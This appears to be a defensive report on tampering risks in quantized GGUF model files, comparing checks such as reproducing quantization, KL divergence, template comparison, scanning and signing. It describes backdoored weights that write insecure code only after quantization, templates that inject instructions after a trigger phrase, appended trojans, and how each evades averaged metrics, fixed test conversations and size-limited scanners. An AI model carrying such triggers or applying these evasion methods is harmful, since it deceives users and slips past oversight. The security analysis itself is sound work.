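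Unsloth replaces files to improve them as well as to repair them. On August 19, 2026, Unsloth moved its Qwen3.8-27B files to a new quantization method, according to its *Qwen3.8*. Unsloth describes the earlier files as an early preview, and its download figures suggest that the change came about five days after release. By then, people had downloaded its Qwen3.8 files millions of times. To save about 500 MB, Unsloth also removed MTP, a component that helps a model generate text faster by predicting several tokens ahead, from the smallest versions. A user who relied on MTP would notice the difference.

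Frequent revisions make it harder to tell what a file contains. Unsloth's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct-GGUF* received new files on January 12, 2026, roughly a month after users had begun discussing the repository. One user asked for a changelog, and another later asked Unsloth to remake the files to benefit from improvements in llama.cpp. Good re-packagers regularly change templates and replace weights, so users can't treat such a change as suspicious in itself. Mir2k's template change on November 26 would have looked much the same in a list of updates.

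Correction times range from days for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.8 files to at least two years for some of the Ollama library files that Patodiya examined. Users who have already downloaded a model don't get the correction unless they download the model again.

### No known quantization-conditioned attack in the wild

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a quantization-conditioned attack outside the laboratory. Egashira and colleagues showed that such an attack could work on GGUF, but the attackers described here all used templates, scripts or hidden programs.

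The effort required is a plausible reason. Mir2k only had to append a program and edit a template, not train a model. Someone who wants passwords or cryptocurrency gains little from a model that writes insecure code, because they would still have to find the resulting software and break into it. The attack makes more sense for someone who is targeting a particular company and knows which model its programmers use.

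An attack could also have gone unnoticed. If a model had been tampered with to write insecure code, each flaw would look like an ordinary programming mistake, and a company that found one would probably fix the program without suspecting the model file.

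## What can be checked in a quantized file, and by whom

A company that suspected a model file could first try to reproduce it. It would download the developer's original, quantize it with the re-packager's settings and compare the two files. If the weights match exactly, the re-packager did not tamper with them.

### Making the file again

In localbench's Gemma 4 31B comparison, the four uploaders' Q8_0 files had identical results, which gives some reason to think this can work. Localbench compared the files' predictions rather than their bytes, but files with different weights would almost certainly have scored at least slightly differently.

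Q8_0 is easy to reproduce because the quantizer has almost no choices to make. The tool rounds by a fixed rule without searching for a better scale, and quantizers have little reason to use an importance matrix. *Quantization and Deployment for Finetuned Models*, a guide from the network security project Stratosphere Linux IPS, omits the matrix for Q8_0 because the type already loses so little.

With smaller types, honest quantizers can use different sample text for the importance matrix and treat individual layers differently. Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* lists options for leaving the output layer unquantized, choosing a separate type for the token embeddings, and applying the importance matrix to only some of the weights.

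The tool's version and the way it was compiled matter too. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once, while others round after each operation. With two-digit arithmetic, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.03 gives 1.5 if rounded only at the end, but 1.4 if the product is rounded first. Differences this small can occasionally change the scale that the quantization tool selects. Liu and Tsai cite a proposed change to llama.cpp that turns off the merging so that every compiler and processor produces the same bits.

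To make a k-quant file repeatable, a re-packager would have to publish:

- the exact revision of the original model
- the llama.cpp version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor
- the full quantization command, including any choices for individual layers
- the importance matrix itself, since recomputing it from the sample text on other hardware may give slightly different numbers

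None of this is much work for someone who has just made the file. Liu and Tsai also cite ggufpacker, a 2026 project that publishes recipes of this kind along with signed records from different machines. GGUF files can already record the names of the importance matrix and its sample text, but uploaders can remove them. point.free's *Quantizing Gemma 4's MTP drafters* shows how, apparently for the harmless reason that the entries can reveal folder names on the quantizer's computer.

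A checker should compare weights rather than whole files, because a corrected template or an extra line of metadata changes the file's hash even if the weights are identical. The llama.cpp program *llama-gguf-hash* computes a separate hash for each tensor, so a checker can also see which tensors differ between two copies. Its default hash, xxh64, is fast but not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so SHA-256 is the better choice.

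Anyone with the original can run the check, but downloading it takes 16 GB for Llama 3.1 8B and about 810 GB for the 405B version. Most users chose a quantized copy to avoid such a large download. The check is more practical for a researcher or for Hugging Face, whose storage system already looks for repeated data to save space. In a post on bartowski's activity page, the user jsulz reports that different quantized versions of one model share a considerable portion of their bytes. Hugging Face could perhaps also tell visitors which uploads match.

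Publishing the sample text carries a small risk. If a quantizer reuses the same text for every model, an attacker preparing a poisoned original can compute the importance matrix in advance. The risk seems worth accepting, because outsiders couldn't check anything if the text were secret.

### Measuring how far predictions drift

If the bytes don't match, or the settings are unknown, a checker can compare what the two models predict. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. KL divergence measures how far the quantized model's probabilities, *q*, are from the full-precision model's, *p*:

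KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The full-precision model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the quantized copy gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. If the copy instead gave them 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76.

Testers usually report the average divergence over many positions, which can hide a rare trigger. If a copy had a divergence of 0.0367 at almost all of the 250,000 tokens in localbench's test and 1.76 at 25 positions after a trigger phrase, its average would rise only to 0.0369. Reporting the largest divergences as well would expose those 25 positions, but only if the trigger phrase appeared in the test text. The phrase is much more likely to be absent, since only the attacker knows it.

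The choice of text also strongly affects the results for honestly made files. Even at Q8_0, localbench measured 0.466 on long documents and 0.069 on science questions. Both figures are surprisingly high for a type that barely raises perplexity, and some of the difference may come from the method, which used only the 40 most likely tokens at each position. The figures are still useful for ranking files within the same test.

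A low divergence score is weak evidence against a deliberate attack. QuRA, for example, chooses its rounding so that the model's outputs on ordinary examples stay close to the original's. The comparison is more promising for detecting poisoned originals. The Llama model that Egashira and colleagues attacked wrote secure code in full precision and mostly insecure code at Q4_K_M, so a test on programming tasks should find substantial disagreement, though a test on encyclopedia articles might not.

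The tester must run the full-precision model, which for Gemma 4 31B means loading about 62 GB of weights. Most home users can't do this, but someone else could run the model once on a fixed text and publish its output probabilities for users to compare with those from their own files.

### Comparing the chat template with the original

Templates are much easier to check than weights. *ggufdoctor*, a free tool released in 2026, downloads only the file's header and uses the repository's "base_model" entry to find the developer's model. It runs the same ten conversations through both templates and compares the text that would reach the model. It compares this text rather than the template code because re-packagers often rewrite the code without changing the result.

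On September 3, 2026, the project surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two per publisher. It could compare 185 with their originals, and 26 of those (14.1%) gave the model a different prompt. Weighted by downloads, the share was 26.8%. In 20 of the 26, the difference affected conversations that use software tools. Four of those 20 differed nowhere else, so people who only chat with them would see nothing wrong. The survey does not suggest that anybody made these changes maliciously, and many were probably accidents or workarounds for bugs.

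Of the other 215 repositories, 71 listed no base model and 59 listed one that no longer exists on Hugging Face. Nearly a third of the sample therefore had no working link to an original, so no one could repeat the quantization without finding the original elsewhere.

Comparing results on ten fixed conversations is a good way to find mistakes, but it can easily miss attacks. It would have exposed Mir2k's altered template at once, because that template changed every conversation. But a template that adds an instruction only after a certain phrase would produce clean text on all ten unless one contained the phrase.

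Finding such a template requires reading its code. *Canary*, a 2026 audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, checked templates without running them, looking for warning signs such as behavior that depends on what the user types. It flagged 24 templates. Twenty contained commands that would run in a program with the old llama-cpp-python flaw, and the other four changed the conversation without running any code. One of those four was in a repository with "test" in its name, so some of these files may be demonstrations by researchers. *Canary* advertises zero false positives but describes its findings as prompts for review rather than verdicts, and the second description is more believable.

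An earlier survey, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, found nothing malicious. In January 2026, Hodgkinson collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk and narrowed it down to roughly 50 distinct templates worth reading. Many differed from the template shown in the repository, but only in style or to suit a particular program. *Canary*'s findings may differ because of later uploads, or because rare templates were lost when Hodgkinson reduced the data.

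A user should check the template in the downloaded file rather than the one displayed online, since Fogel showed that the two can differ. llama.cpp users can also bypass the file's template by adding one option to the command that supplies a reviewed template from a separate file, as ThreatRoundup recommends. If that template comes from the developer's repository, an altered one in the GGUF file has no effect.

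Ollama is less predictable because it replaces some files' templates with its own. According to *ggufdoctor*, it counts the single-character edits between the file's template and each of 37 known ones. If the closest match needs fewer than 100 edits, Ollama substitutes one of its own 19 templates. Nine of ten real templates the project examined matched nothing on the list, so Ollama would use them unchanged. This may explain how the altered templates of Fogel and colleagues could work in Ollama.

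### Rebuilding the file without the unused bytes

Düzgün released an open-source tool, gguf-radar, with the November 2026 findings on Mir2k and timdedid. It looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running anything, and it can write a new GGUF file with the weights unchanged. In principle, a program can easily remove extra data at the end of a file, such as Mir2k's trojan, by copying only the byte ranges listed in the tensor table.

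Düzgün reports that the tool cleans four hiding places, two of which real malware has used. Users can run it on their own machines if they have room for a second copy of the file. They don't need the original model or to know what they are looking for.

The rebuilt file keeps any misbehavior trained into the weights, as expected if the weights are unchanged. It would probably also keep a program hidden in the weights' least significant bits, a method that Düzgün traces to a 2021 study called EvilModel. Rebuilding also changes the file's hash, so a user who wants to check a published hash or signature has to do so before rebuilding.

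So far, the evidence that gguf-radar works comes from its author. Cornelißen, writing two days after the release, had not tested it and advised readers to look at the code and run it in isolation. The same advice applies to checking tools generally. The package page for *ggufdoctor*, for instance, shows no signed record of where its files came from, so someone using it to check a file from an unknown quantizer would be running a program from another unknown developer.

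### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans uploads automatically and at its own expense. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, each time somebody changes a repository. Cisco later announced that it would scan every public file on the site with an updated ClamAV engine. Hugging Face also works with the security companies JFrog and VirusTotal (2025) on tools that look for unsafe code in pickle and similar formats.

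The site evidently does not scan "every file" with ClamAV. A user in the forum thread *ClamAV* asked how the site handled files too big for the scanner, and it seems to skip them, given the 2 GB limit that Cornelißen reported. At Q4_K_M, this limit excludes most models with more than about 3 billion weights, which are the ones most people want.

Raising the limit would help only a little, because the scanners would have a reasonable chance of finding Mir2k's uncompressed trojan, but not an altered template or weights that produce insecure code. The absence of a warning on a GGUF page is therefore evidence about only a small part of the problem.

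### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets a user confirm that a file is exactly the one a particular publisher approved. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common way of signing models. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature as a separate file. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public certificate, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If one byte of any file has changed, the check fails. This works for GGUF as well as safetensors because the signature is stored outside the model files.

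NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalog, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can verify a model with a free tool and a few commands, but under NVIDIA's instructions they download the certificate from the same service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service might replace both, so a careful user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit.

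Google's Kaggle, another company-run hub, has also adopted the specification, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Liu and Tsai describe missing links to signed weights, which suggests that community quantizers had largely not adopted it by October 2026. NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face could change this, but NVIDIA has not announced any plan to do so.

A re-packager can't pass on the developer's signature, because quantization changes the bytes that the signature covers, so somebody has to sign the new file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates two claims that such a signature could support: that a certain person released this exact file (integrity), and that a certain process produced it from a certain original (provenance).

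The mathematics can establish only the first claim. A dishonest re-packager can put a valid signature on a false description of how they made a file. Signing does make the description hard to deny later, and if it includes a full recipe, outsiders can test it by repeating the quantization. CoSAI's proposed penalty for a false claim is that users stop trusting the signer, which would matter far more to an established quantizer such as bartowski than to someone who opened an account four days ago.

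Signatures are most useful against someone who changes a good file after it has been signed. If an attacker took over TheBloke's account but not a separately stored signing key, replacement files would fail the signature check, provided users ran it. A conversion service is harder to protect this way. If the program that opens untrusted models also holds the signing key, as Hugging Face's converter once held its access token, an attacker who compromised that program could sign altered files too.

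### Quantized files from the developer

Cornelißen suggests the simpler precaution of using the developer's own GGUF release, if there is one, and reaching it through a link on the developer's website. This removes the re-packager. The only drawback is that the developer may offer only a few quantization types.

Developers make mistakes too. One of the 26 mismatched templates in the *ggufdoctor* survey was in Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, where it produced a different prompt from the original model's template when a conversation used tools. This is still much better than an unexplained difference in a stranger's file, because the Qwen team knows which version it intended.

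An official release is only as trustworthy as its developer. An attacker who releases a poisoned fine-tune under a new name is that model's developer, so the attacker's GGUF files are the official ones.

### Why a poisoned original passes

If a volunteer quantizes a model prepared with the method of Egashira and colleagues and publishes every setting, a reviewer can repeat the process and reproduce the file byte for byte, but the quantized model will still write insecure code.

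The same check would have exposed a volunteer who altered the weights of a sound model, so it is the best test of a re-packager, but it doesn't test the original model. It could even do harm if users took "reproduced by three independent people" to mean that the model was safe.

The table sets out what each check would do about the four ways the chain can fail.

| Check | Poisoned original, honest re-packager | Dishonest re-packager | Hijacked conversion service | Honest mistake |
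| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the quantization | Misses it | Finds altered weights | Finds altered weights | Finds wrong settings, but not a bug in the shared tool |
| KL divergence from full precision | May find it with suitable prompts | Misses rare triggers | Misses rare triggers | Finds serious damage |
| Compare the template with the developer's | Misses it | Finds altered templates | Finds altered templates | Finds the wrong template |
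| Rebuild with gguf-radar | No effect on the weights | Removes hidden bytes | Removes hidden bytes | No effect |
| Hugging Face's malware scans | Miss it | May find known malware in small files | May find known malware in small files | Miss it |
| Check the re-packager's signature | Misses it | Misses it, but identifies the signer | Finds changes made after signing | Misses it |
| Use the developer's quantized file | No help if the developer is the attacker | Avoids the re-packager | Avoids an outside service | Less likely, but possible |

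Only comparing predictions could detect a poisoned original, and only if the prompts bring out the behavior. Testing directly whether the quantized model writes insecure code or refuses without good reason has the same limitation. The alternative is to disrupt the attack during quantization with a defense such as ReQOR.

### Who is responsible for checking

CoSAI has published the closest thing to a rule. In its guidance, CoSAI tells anyone who alters a model, explicitly including by quantization, to sign the result. It also tells users to verify signatures before loading a model, and recommends that hubs verify them after upload and consider rejecting files that fail. But CoSAI labels the document as outside its standards process, so no volunteer or website has to follow it. Even those who follow it fully don't have to compare a quantized copy with its original.

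Hugging Face leaves much of the judgment to repository owners and the people who download their files. Its scanning page advises owners to remove suspicious files, and Hugging Face suggests that people who download pickle files choose users they trust and rely on signed commits. The site can also remove files under its content policy, as it did with the Mir2k and timdedid repositories. Stokel-Walker has questioned how consistently Hugging Face applies the policy to uncensored models.

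Volunteers could reasonably object to stricter duties. By early 2025, mradermacher had published 5,401 models, and most repositories hold many versions. If a behavior test took ten minutes, testing just one version of each model would have taken more than five weeks of continuous computing. Some volunteers would probably stop, leaving users with fewer choices and more abandoned files. People who publish under a pseudonym may also worry about signing, but the OpenSSF specification accepts self-signed certificates, so a re-packager can keep one key for years without giving a legal name.

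This is a good argument against making volunteers test behavior, but a much weaker one against asking them to publish settings and hashes, which a script can record while it makes the file. Hugging Face could check templates, since it already has the files. Hodgkinson's scanner needed about ten seconds per repository and read only the first 20 MB of a file, so running something similar on each upload would take little compute. Repeating the quantization takes far more, but Hugging Face could do it for only the few hundred most popular files. It could also require GGUF uploaders to name the original model, which 71 of the 400 popular repositories in the *ggufdoctor* survey did not do.
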